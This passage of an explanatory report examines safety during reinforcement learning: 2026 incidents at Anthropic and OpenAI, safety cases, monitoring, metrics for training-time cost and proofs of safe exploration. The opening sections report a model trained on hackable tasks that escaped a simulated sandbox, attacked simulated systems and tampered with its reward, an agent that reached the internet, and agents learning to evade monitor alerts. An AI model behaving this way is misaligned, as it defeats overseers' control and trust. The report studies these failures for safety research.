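Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks also contributed to the July evaluation incidents. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 tasks from its real collection that were open to reward hacking. It then placed the model in scenarios resembling those incidents, with another language model simulating the result of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public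 models misbehaved less.

The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that this training caused the change. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because all 80 tasks had been hacked or could be hacked, and the share is lower in a normal collection. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its tasks for problems including reward hacking and simple breakage. The company does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the July incidents.

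If Anthropic is right, training in a sealed environment is not enough, because an agent could cheat in training without harming anyone and carry the habit into a setting where its actions have real effects. The safety failure would occur at deployment but begin during learning, so a designer who looked only at damage done in training would miss it. In a later account of the July incidents, Anthropic added that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

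### Safety cases before training

After the September incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The proposal drew on the safety case, which is used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

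OpenAI's proposal shifts the safety discussion from deployment to training. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and combine better training tasks, stronger isolation and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend that developers keep tamper-proof records of the agent's activity so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

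A safety case depends on its assumptions being true. The September run already had a safety case, which OpenAI explained "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. An alert did reach staff, but the automatic stop failed, so detection alone did not end the run promptly. The safety argument for the robot trained in a simulator also depends on an assumption, and it no longer holds if the limit u on the simulator's error is too low.

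Outside scrutiny could expose weak assumptions before an agent does. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that three US federal agencies had recommended ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation, including checking that containment works before agents resume.

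### The missing cost signal

The September agent and the wheeled robot both learn by trial and error, and both can cause trouble before they have a good policy. In both cases, a designer can add a component that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic built one for its evaluations that works much like a robot's safety filter. It stops a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then adapted it for higher-risk training.

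The robot, however, also receives a cost, so a researcher can check each policy π_n against the limit d. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents give no equivalent number for language-model agents. The penalty IANS reported was part of the reward and had no separate limit. Anthropic gives the share of its tasks that had defects, but not the rate of harmful actions per episode. Without such a number, nobody can tell how much safer a pause and new safeguards made training, and these agents are hard to include in a benchmark.

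A monitor's alerts could be counted to supply the missing cost, but they contain errors. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. In a CMDP, the agent learns safe behaviour from the cost itself, whereas a language-model agent trained on a monitor's alerts may learn to avoid the alerts instead of the behaviour that causes them. Anthropic changed its monitor for training to avoid rewarding evasion, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the reasoning remains useful to the people and programs monitoring it. Robotics researchers can give the agent every cost they measure, because a cost calculated from the robot's true position falls only when the robot stays out of danger areas.

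## How can safety during learning be measured?

The simulator gives a cost at every step, so the wheeled robot's ten million training steps produce ten million costs. Researchers have to reduce these to a few numbers to compare methods, and the ranking can depend on which numbers they choose.

This example uses three invented training runs of the wheeled robot. Each run has five episodes of 1,000 steps. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a danger area, and the cost limit d is 25 per episode.

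| Run | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 5 |

Run A starts badly and improves. Run B exceeds the limit by the same amount in every episode, and run C has one episode with a very high cost but almost no cost in the others. K_m is the cost of episode m, and M is the number of episodes. For simplicity, the example treats each K_m as the expected cost of the policy that produced it, although a single episode gives only a rough estimate.

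| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | K_1 + … + K_M | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost rate | Total cost ÷ total steps | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Share of episodes above the limit | Number with K_m > d, ÷ M | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Excess score | Average of max(K_m − d, 0), ÷ d | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Worst episode | Largest K_m | 100 | 40 | 195 |
| Final episode | K_M | 5 | 40 | 5 |

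The final episode's cost reflects safety at deployment, and only runs A and C end within the limit.

### Total cost and cost rate

The three runs are equally safe by total cost. This is correct if every unit of cost represents the same amount of real damage. For example, a robot that breaks one vase on each unsafe step breaks 200 vases in every run, regardless of when those steps occur.

Total cost ignores the length of the run. A robot that breaks 200 vases in 500 episodes has the same total as one that breaks 200 in five episodes. Total cost also ignores how much the robot did, so a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) advises against treating its cost results on a simulated driving task as a safety ranking, because cost there rises with the distance travelled.

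The cost rate corrects for length:

ρ_c = (sum of all costs in training) ÷ (number of environment steps in training)

Ray and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019 and called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main argument was that it corresponds directly to outcomes, because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. It also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths and is easy to check against the limit. If episodes last T steps on average, the average training episode met the limit when ρ_c × T ≤ d. In the example, 0.04 × 1,000 is 40, which exceeds the limit of 25, so all three runs fail this test. The highest acceptable cost rate would be 0.025.

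They admitted two weaknesses of the cost rate. First, a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a run with a steady cost, as runs B and C show, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable. Second, a much longer run can "average away" harm done early in training. If run A continued for four more episodes with a cost of 5 each, its total cost would rise to 220 over 9,000 steps. Its cost rate would fall to 0.0244, which is within the limit, even though the first two episodes would have been just as dangerous.

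Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that ends within the limit above any agent that does not, whatever their cost rates. If two agents both end within the limit after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. Runs A and C therefore beat run B, and the return decides between A and C. Putting the final policy first makes sense if it will run for much longer than training did. Over 1,000 further episodes, run B's policy would add 40,000 unsafe steps and run A's would add 5,000. This priority makes less sense if the worst danger is in training and nobody plans to use the policy afterwards.

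To average results over several tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each method's cost rate by that of plain PPO, which ignores costs, on the same task. A result of 0.25 means the method's cost rate was a quarter of PPO's. That can still be too high. If PPO's cost rate is 0.2, a quarter of it is 0.05, which is twice the acceptable rate in the example.

### Excess over the limit

The excess score in the table is a simplified version of a measure in CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues call it cumulative violation. They compute it from the training curve:

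CumViol = 1 / (d × (T_1 − T_0)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the episode cost after t steps of training, and the integral runs from the start of training, T_0, to its end, T_1. A score of 0 means that the cost never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit. By this measure run B is the safest, with a score of 0.60, even though it is the only run that never meets the limit. Its five small excesses add up to 75, compared with 110 for run A and 170 for run C.

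This ranking is right if harm begins only above the limit and is proportional to the excess, as it might be in a river that can absorb 25 units of a pollutant a day. If every unit does damage, the measure leaves out the harm below the limit, so a robot with a cost of 25 in every episode scores 0, the same as a robot with no cost. Ray and colleagues rejected measures of this kind for that reason, arguing that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. The formula also divides by the limit d, so the score is undefined when d is 0.

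The maximum in the formula prevents safe episodes from making up for unsafe ones. Theoretical papers draw the same distinction. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) contrasts two totals, which for a cost limit are:

Cancel violation: sum of (J_c(π_m) − d) over all episodes

Hard violation: sum of max(J_c(π_m) − d, 0) over all episodes

In the example, the cancel violation is 200 − 125 = 75 for every run. Four more episodes with a cost of 5 would bring run A's total down to −5, which counts as safe. Comparing the cost rate with the limit has the same weakness. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not consider such compensation safe in practice. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, they present an algorithm whose hard violation over M episodes grows no faster than about √M, ignoring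 logarithmic factors. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as training continues.

Even this guarantee allows serious harm early on, because the average can shrink even if the first few episodes were very unsafe. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) describes a similar result as approximate safety in most episodes, not in every one.

Unsafe and safe steps can also cancel within an episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the maximum at each step:

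Step-wise violation = sum of max(c(s) − τ, 0) over all steps

where c(s) is the cost in state s and τ is the highest safe value. If c is the temperature of a reactor and τ its maximum, an hour spent well below the maximum does not offset ten minutes above it. For the wheeled robot, whose cost is either 0 or 1, setting τ to 0 makes the step-wise violation equal to the total cost.

### Bad episodes and long stretches

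Another approach is to report separately how often the agent exceeds the limit and by how much. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the share of training episodes above the limit, the size of the violations in those episodes and the average cost over training. In the example, run C is best by frequency, with only one episode in five above the limit. This is the right ranking if each breach shuts down the plant for an inspection, regardless of its size. But run C is worst by size, because its one violation exceeds the limit by 170, while the average is 55 for run A and 15 for run B. The excess score is the frequency multiplied by this average size and divided by d, so the two separate numbers contain more information than the score.

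The worst episode is a better guide if large violations do disproportionate damage. Suppose the danger areas are hot plates and the robot's tyres melt after 50 steps on them in one episode. The robot would survive run B but not runs A or C. But the largest value can rise but never fall as a run gets longer, so it is fair only for comparing runs of similar length. One unlucky episode can also decide the result.

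*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures how quickly an agent returns to safety after a violation. Run A takes two episodes to return to the limit, run C takes one, and run B never does. This measure is useful if someone can keep people away until the robot is safe again, but it doesn't measure the damage the robot does in the meantime.

None of these numbers shows how the unsafe steps were distributed within an episode. Eckel and colleagues, who argue that long stays in danger are worse than brief ones, propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, L_m, by the length of the episode, T_m. They then take the largest result in each batch of episodes and average these values over all batches:

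EMCC = average over batches of (largest L_m ÷ T_m in the batch)

Suppose the longest stretches in run A are 20, 15, 10, 5 and 5 steps. In run B, the robot crosses one danger area for 40 steps in every episode. In run C, it clips the corners of danger areas for five steps at a time, 39 times in the third episode and once in the fifth. With one episode per batch, the scores are 0.011 for A, 0.040 for B and 0.002 for C. Run C now looks safest, although it has the worst episode. That is correct if harm builds up through continuous exposure, as when a motor overheats, but wrong if each entry does its own damage, as when 39 short collisions with a person are worse than one long period of contact.

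If the robot instead spent all 195 steps of run C's third episode circling inside one danger area, run C's score would be 0.040, the same as run B's. Because an average can hide such an episode, Eckel and colleagues also average only the highest scores, based on the idea of conditional value at risk. They report this separately for each third of training, so that low scores in later episodes don't lower the result for early ones. In one of their tasks, two methods had the same cost rate of 0.11 but scores of 0.20 and 0.50 in the last third.

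Dividing the total cost by episode length helps when episodes can end early. A one-legged robot that keeps falling over has short episodes and so low total costs, which can make dangerous training look safe. But the score also depends on the number of episodes per batch. In most of the experiments by Eckel and colleagues, on-policy methods collected ten episodes per batch and off-policy methods one. The highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so this difference alone can make the on-policy methods look worse. A low score can also be misleading. One agent learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden zone, which kept its unsafe stretches short. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the score alongside the cost curve.

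### Goals reached and interventions

Two other kinds of count help distinguish a safe robot from one that does nothing or relies on help. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without any violation. If any cost counts as a violation and the robot reached a goal in every episode, run C would score 3 and the other runs 0. A parked robot would also score 0. One reason the paper gives for using this measure is that it is less sensitive to extreme outliers than average cost. But an extreme outlier may be the accident that matters most. The count treats run C's third episode, with a cost of 195, the same as its fifth, with a cost of 5.

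If a person or a safety filter can override the robot, researchers can count the interventions:

I = number of steps on which the action carried out differs from the action the agent chose

Suppose a filter was active in all three runs and the first table shows the costs that remained. The filter replaced 30 actions in run A (all in the first three episodes), 100 in run B and none in run C. Run C has the lowest count only because the filter failed to detect the danger in the third episode. The count of interventions is useful if the filter catches nearly every dangerous action and each intervention has a drawback of its own, such as taking up an operator's time. It can also show whether the agent is learning to act safely without the filter, as in run A, where the interventions stop. But a filter that overrides many harmless actions produces a high count even if the robot is never in danger,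 so the count has to be reported with a measure of the harm that still occurs.

### Which experience counts?

The results of all these formulas depend on which of the agent's episodes researchers include. The most common choice is between the episodes the agent learns from and separate test episodes. Suppose the wheeled robot in run B takes random exploratory actions during training, and researchers test it without those actions after each training episode. If each test episode has a cost of 10, a report based on the tests will show a safe run, even though the robot has a cost of 40 in every training episode.

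Test episodes are useful for checking the requirement J_c(π_n) ≤ d, because it concerns an expected cost, which a single training episode measures poorly. Vignola and colleagues impose this requirement on every policy their agent carries out, but estimate the expected cost from separate evaluation runs. These runs can show more reliably whether a policy was within the limit, provided that they include the same exploratory actions as training. They do not measure how much damage the agent did while learning. On a physical robot, test episodes can also cause damage, which has to be added to the total.

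CRAX's documentation is ambiguous about whether cumulative violation is measured in training or test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues define it using the "evaluated" cost, which suggests test episodes. However, they calculate the score from training curves, and elsewhere they state that the reported costs come from training, recorded every million steps. Only the final scores clearly come from tests, with 128 episodes for each trained policy. Cumulative violation therefore probably measures the agent's behaviour in training episodes.

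The interval of a million steps also matters because it can contain 500 full-length episodes of the humanoid task, and a single average over those episodes could hide large differences. In the example, if researchers averaged each run's costs before applying the maximum, every run would have an average of 40 and an excess score of 0.60, so Run C's terrible episode would not affect its ranking.

Researchers could also count violations only after an initial learning period. This would be reasonable for studying whether a method remains stable near the limit, but it would be a poor measure of safety during learning, because an inexperienced agent often explores most dangerously at the start. Leaving out just the first episode of run A would remove half of its total cost.

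Published results can also leave out failed runs. Suppose researchers stop run C after its third episode, change the seed and publish only the second attempt. The published cost rate may be excellent, even though the robot spent 195 steps in danger areas during the first attempt. For a real machine, an accurate count has to include runs that researchers abandoned, that ended in a software fault or that damaged the robot too badly for it to continue.

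Tuning can involve more experience than the published runs. Before training an agent, researchers choose settings such as how far each update changes the network, often by trying several values. Ray and colleagues tuned their methods by hand and did not include those trials in the cost rates. Tomilin and colleagues published their trials in detail. For PPOLag on Point Goal, they tested 11 combinations of the general settings, each with three seeds and 300 million steps per seed. These trials total 9.9 billion steps, about twice the 5 billion in the ten main runs at the same difficulty level. The cumulative violation score covers only the main runs.

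Tuning in a simulator uses only computing time. If researchers choose the settings there and then train once on a real robot, they need to count only the real run. If they tune on the robot itself, most of the damage may happen before the first reported run.

### One run out of many

Researchers usually repeat training with several seeds and report the average, which can hide unsafe runs. Suppose A, B and C are three seeds of the same method. Their average costs in the five episodes are 46.7, 33.3, 86.7, 16.7 and 16.7. The final average is within the limit, although run B ends at 40. The highest average, 86.7, is less than half the cost of run C's worst episode. The averaged curve has an excess score of 0.73, whereas the average of the three separate scores is 0.95, because averaging the costs first lets the safe runs offset the unsafe ones.

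*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports tests after training in which one method had an average cost of 22.06 over five runs, but only three of the five runs were within the cost limit.

The average damage across seeds helps predict the total damage from a thousand robots that train separately. But the owner of a single turbine needs to know how likely one run is to go badly, and how badly it could go. Running more seeds makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

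The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For four runs with costs of 5, 5, 5 and 195, it is 5. This is useful for comparing typical performance, but here it leaves out the run that would concern the owner most. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the interquartile mean over ten seeds, along with the largest violation in any episode and the worst seed's share of safe episodes. Those figures come from tests of trained policies, each chosen from several saved during its run, but researchers could report the same measures for training.

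Even the worst seed's result is informative only if there are enough seeds. If one training run in ten goes badly wrong, the chance that a study with n seeds contains no such run is 0.9^n. This is 73 per cent for the three seeds that Ray and colleagues used, 35 per cent for the ten in the main CRAX comparison and 12 per cent for twenty. Close agreement between a few runs gives little reassurance. On two CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that the average of the first three seeds looked more precise than the average of all twenty, because those three happened to agree.

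## Can an agent learn without ever making an unsafe mistake?

An agent can complete twenty training runs without a safety violation and still commit one in the twenty-first, so a designer who needs more certainty needs a proof. Researchers have proved that some agents stay safe throughout learning, but the proofs depend on knowledge the agent has before it starts learning.

### A robot and a closed door

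Suppose a robot works in one of two buildings with identical corridors, each ending in a closed door. In building A, the room behind the door is full of parcels, and delivering them is the robot's only source of reward. In building B, the room contains a furnace that destroys the robot as soon as it opens the door.

1. Until the robot opens the door, it observes the same things in both buildings, so it cannot tell which one it is in.
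2. Opening the door in building B causes damage that nobody can undo.
3. The robot has to be safe in either building, so it must never open the door in building B. Because it cannot tell the buildings apart, it must never open the door in building A either.
4. In building A, a robot that never opens the door earns nothing, however long it trains.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Acting at random doesn't solve it. If the robot opens the door with probability 0.1 in building A, it does the same in building B, and so has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed there.

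A robot that waits in the corridor is safe in both buildings, so the argument does not rule out safety itself. But guaranteeing the robot's safety requires knowing beforehand that waiting is safe. If the corridor might also be dangerous, not even the robot's first move is guaranteed to be safe.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches similarly bleak results for agents meant to become optimal in any environment. It notes that much of the field avoids the problem by assuming ergodic environments, where every mistake is recoverable. That assumption removes the second step of the argument. If a mechanic repairs the robot after every episode, the robot can open the door and learn from the result.

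### A thermometer and a bound

Suppose the robot has a thermometer, and its designer knows that a furnace always heats the door above 40 °C. A reading of 22 °C then shows that the robot is in building A, so it can safely open the door. The reading would be useless without the known link between hot doors and furnaces.

Even a little prior knowledge of this kind can be enough to tell which way of learning is safer. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers.

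The robot could also use a limit on how quickly danger changes from place to place. Suppose the door is a wire gate, the robot fails above 60 °C, and the temperature never changes by more than 10 °C per metre. If the robot measures 30 °C at the gate, a point two metres beyond it can be at most 50 °C. With g(x) as the temperature at point x and d(x, x′) as the distance between two points, the assumption is

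|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

A function that satisfies this assumption is called Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant, here 10. An insulated door would break the assumption because the temperature could jump from one side to the other. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives a discontinuous safety function as an example where safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge.

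A bound of this kind helps only near familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove this in *Learning When Not to Learn* for an agent that can either act or abstain in each round. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. In their proof, there are T rounds, and every situation lies at a distance T from the familiar one. Acting gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 1 − L × T in the other, and a coin toss decides which world the agent is in.

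With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, an agent that never acts misses out on an average of 500 in reward. An agent that acts even once could lose 999, and loses about 500 on average. Both worlds satisfy the Lipschitz bound, which is too loose at that distance for the agent to distinguish them.

### Growing a set of safe states

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) builds a procedure called SafeOpt on this idea. The designer supplies L and a seed set containing at least one choice known to be safe. SafeOpt measures the results of safe choices and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point, to work out which other choices must be safe. Sui and colleagues applied it to movie recommendation and to choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries.

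For the robot, let U(x) be the highest temperature at x that is consistent with its measurements. The robot can certify a new square x′ as cool enough if some square x in its safe set satisfies

U(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ 60

The corridor below is an invented example with squares one metre apart. The robot starts in square 0, which the designer knows is safe. It has not measured the other squares.

| Square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
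|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature (°C) | 35 | 37 | 41 | 51 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 52 | 42 |

The thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, but for simplicity its readings in this example are exactly right. It reads 35 °C in square 0, so as far as the robot knows, the true temperature there could be as high as 37 °C. The temperature could then be as high as 47 °C in square 1, 57 °C in square 2 and 67 °C in square 3, so the robot certifies squares 1 and 2.

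The robot moves to square 2 and reads 41. The worst case in square 3 is now 43 + 10 = 53, so the robot certifies that square too. In square 3 it reads 51, which gives a worst case of 63 for square 4, so it cannot go further. Repeated readings could remove the measurement error, but the worst case would still be 51 + 10 = 61, which is above the limit of 60. Square 4 is safe, at 59 °C, but the robot cannot establish this without entering it.

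SafeOpt considers only the certified choices that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best, and tries the most uncertain of them. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every choice SafeOpt tries is safe. With the same probability, it eventually finds a choice almost as good as the best one it can safely reach.

SafeOpt can jump straight from one choice to another, but a robot has to travel and can get stuck. Suppose a steep ramp leads from square 2 down into a pit. The pit is cool, at 35 °C, but the robot cannot climb out. SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, therefore lets the agent enter a state only if the algorithm has certified that state as safe, the agent can reach it from the current safe set, and the agent can get back through certified states. SafeMDP rejects the pit because it fails the last condition.

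Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP explores everything that meets these conditions, up to a chosen accuracy, with a high probability of never entering an unsafe state. They demonstrate SafeMDP in a simulation of a rover on digital terrain maps. The algorithm learns which places are dangerous, but it must be given in advance where each action leads.

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach in 2017 to continuous states and to systems whose movements are partly unknown. They check for a way back with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls as the system returns towards a resting point. If the number is certain to fall from every state in a region, the system can return from anywhere in it. Wendl and colleagues point out that this method computes the safe set by dividing the state space into a grid, which becomes impractical with many state variables.

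### Good regions behind danger

Squares 7 and 8 are safe, but the robot never reaches them because squares 5 and 6 are too hot. Better measurements would not help, because any value of L small enough to certify square 7 from square 3 would also wrongly certify square 5, which is closer and is at 68 °C. A correct bound therefore cannot certify any square beyond the hot ones.

This is also true for SafeOpt, even though it could choose a distant option without passing through the ones in between. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best choice reachable from the seed set, not the best choice overall. If the parcels are in square 8, the robot will never get that reward, however long it explores. More prior knowledge could solve the problem, for example if someone carried the robot to square 8 and confirmed that it was safe there. A robot allowed to spend a few seconds above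 60 °C could also cross, but that is a weaker safety requirement.

### Regret in small CMDPs

Other proofs cover CMDPs with a finite number of states and actions. The agent can keep a table of how often it has tried each action in each state and where the action led. It doesn't need a Lipschitz bound, but it has to learn about every state separately. The environment resets after each episode, so the agent can't stay stuck for longer than one episode.

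These proofs measure performance by regret, the reward the agent loses by not following the best safe policy π* from the start. Over M episodes,

Reward regret = sum of (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_m)) over all episodes

In the first section's invented example, the best policy within the cost limit took short detours and had a return of 14. If a robot takes wide detours for 100 episodes, with a return of 9 in each, it falls short by 5 per episode and its regret is 500. The corresponding measure for safety is hard violation, the total excess over the cost limit.

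In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) study an agent that knows only that some safe policy exists. They prove that, for two of their algorithms, reward regret and hard violation grow no faster than about √M, where M is the number of episodes. If the total violation is 50 × √M, it rises from 500 after 100 episodes to 5,000 after 10,000, even though the average per episode falls from 5 to 0.5.

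Violations occur because these algorithms are optimistic. They plan for the environment that offers the most reward within the limit, among all those that fit the data, which encourages the agent to explore what it doesn't know. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives a small example of the danger. With probability p, the agent lands in a state where action a brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Otherwise, it lands in a state where it can earn the same reward at no cost. To keep its expected cost within d, the agent can take action a in the first state with probability at most d/p.

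Suppose d is 0.1 and p is really 0.5, but the agent knows only that p is between 0.25 and 1.

| Assumption about p | Probability of taking a | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: p = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20, twice the limit |
| Correct: p = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10, at the limit |
| Pessimistic: p = 1 | 0.1 | 0.05, within the limit |

The pessimistic agent is safe whatever p is, but it earns less until it has learned more.

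For two simpler algorithms based on adjustable penalties, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the cancel violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. They left open whether such algorithms could also bound the hard violation, which doesn't allow this offsetting. According to *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), Ghosh and colleagues later proved a √M bound on hard violation for a penalty method of this kind.

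### What a known safe policy makes possible

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Its first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a safe policy π_0 whose expected cost c_0 is below the limit d. The difference d − c_0 is the slack.

To judge whether a policy is safe, the algorithm adds a margin to the estimated cost of each action. The margin is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as it collects data. At first, the margins are so large that even π_0 appears to break the limit, but the agent runs it anyway because it is already known to be safe. After enough episodes, the pessimistic cost estimate for π_0 falls well below the limit. The agent can then certify policies that differ slightly from π_0, and it runs the one with the highest estimated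 reward. This is much like adding squares to the robot's safe set, except that the algorithm adds whole policies.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs during training stays within the limit. The guarantee applies to a single training run, not only to the average over many. Reward regret still grows roughly as √M, although the bound is worse when there is less slack.

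*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) describes knowledge of a safe policy as necessary if the constraint must always hold. The agent has to run some policy in its first episode, before it has any data, which supports this claim. However, the agent doesn't need to be given the policy itself if it can work out a safe one from other knowledge.

For example, the agent in *AlwaysSafe* knows how the safety-related part of its environment works. If a robot must avoid stairs, the designer can give it a map of the stairs without telling it where the parcels are. The agent checks each policy against this partial model and learns the rest by exploring. Simão and colleagues prove that the agent never exceeds the expected-cost limit. But the partial model has to include every variable that affects the cost, even indirectly. If moving a parcel can block the robot's route and push it towards the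 stairs, the model must include the parcels.

If the agent knows that a policy with cost c_0 exists but doesn't know the policy itself, it can use Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, which exceeds the limit in some early episodes. They prove that the total violation stays below a fixed number however long training lasts, but this is partly because extra caution in later episodes offsets the early violations.

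### What "zero violation" allows

Even the strongest of these results limits only expected cost. Liaw and Plaut observe that zero-violation proofs generally depend on a known amount of slack and a bound on how bad a single step can be. Together, these allow the agent to occasionally take an untried action that might be terrible.

Suppose π_0 has an expected cost of 5, the limit is 25, and an episode can cost at most 1,000. The robot follows π_0 in 98 per cent of episodes and opens the door in 2 per cent. Its expected cost is then at most 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9, which is within the limit in both buildings. But over 50 episodes it has a 64 per cent chance of opening the door at least once. If there is a furnace behind the door, the robot has the worst possible episode, and this does not count as a violation under the theorem.

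The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. One example is a grid of 100 squares with four actions, ten steps per episode, at most one unit of reward per step and a slack of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Liu and colleagues' regret bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 40 billion episodes, and the bound for DOPE, which is also optimistic about how the environment behaves, after about 400 million.

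The actual algorithms may learn much faster than this, but when Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it kept choosing the safe starting policy for long periods. DOPE performed considerably better in their simulations and had no violations.

The more recent *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* extends the theory to environments with too many states to list in a table. It proves zero violation in every episode, provided that costs and movements between states depend linearly on known features of each state and action. The number of episodes in which the agent falls back on its safe policy grows very slowly (logarithmically) as training continues.

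*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit at each step. The agent is told only that a safe policy exists, so the paper bounds the total violation instead of ruling violations out. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), "zero violation" refers to the policy returned at the end of learning, so it describes safety at deployment.

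### Abstaining and asking for help

Liaw and Plaut also present a positive result for agents that can abstain. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and acts only in situations similar enough to those that a mistake cannot do too much harm. If its situations come from a fixed distribution, its average loss per round falls towards zero. The method relies on knowing that abstaining is safe, as it is for a robot in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway.

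An agent can also get the missing information from someone else. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor what to do when a situation is unlike those it has seen, and otherwise relies on the mentor's earlier answers to similar questions. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The robot would ask about the door once and could then handle similar doors alone.

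*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that the total chance of catastrophe can approach zero. This is much stronger than reducing the average chance per step. If the chance at step t were 1/t, the average would approach zero, but a catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

| What the agent has at the start | What researchers have proved | Main limitation |
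|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that a safe policy exists | Average violation falls towards zero (Efroni and colleagues) | Early episodes can be unsafe |
| A safe set, a Lipschitz bound and known movements | Safe exploration of everything within reach (Turchetta and colleagues) | Good regions behind danger stay out of reach |
| A safe policy with known slack | Every policy stays within the expected-cost limit (Liu and colleagues; Bura and colleagues) | Rare, very costly episodes are possible |
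| A model of everything that affects cost | No violation of the expected-cost limit (Simão and colleagues) | Someone has to build the model |
| A safe way to abstain and a Lipschitz bound | Average loss falls towards zero (Liaw and Plaut) | The agent may have to abstain often |
| A mentor and knowledge that carries over between similar states | Average reward approaches the mentor's (Plaut and colleagues) | A capable mentor has to be available |

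These differences make it misleading to compare two methods' violations without stating what each agent had at the start.

### Do the assumptions hold for deep networks?

Deep reinforcement learning makes these guarantees harder to obtain because the agent must generalise to states it has never visited. Wendl and colleagues prove safety throughout learning for a method that uses neural networks in practice. Their proof requires a safe prior policy, a model with reliable margins of error, and known Lipschitz constants for the movements, rewards and costs.

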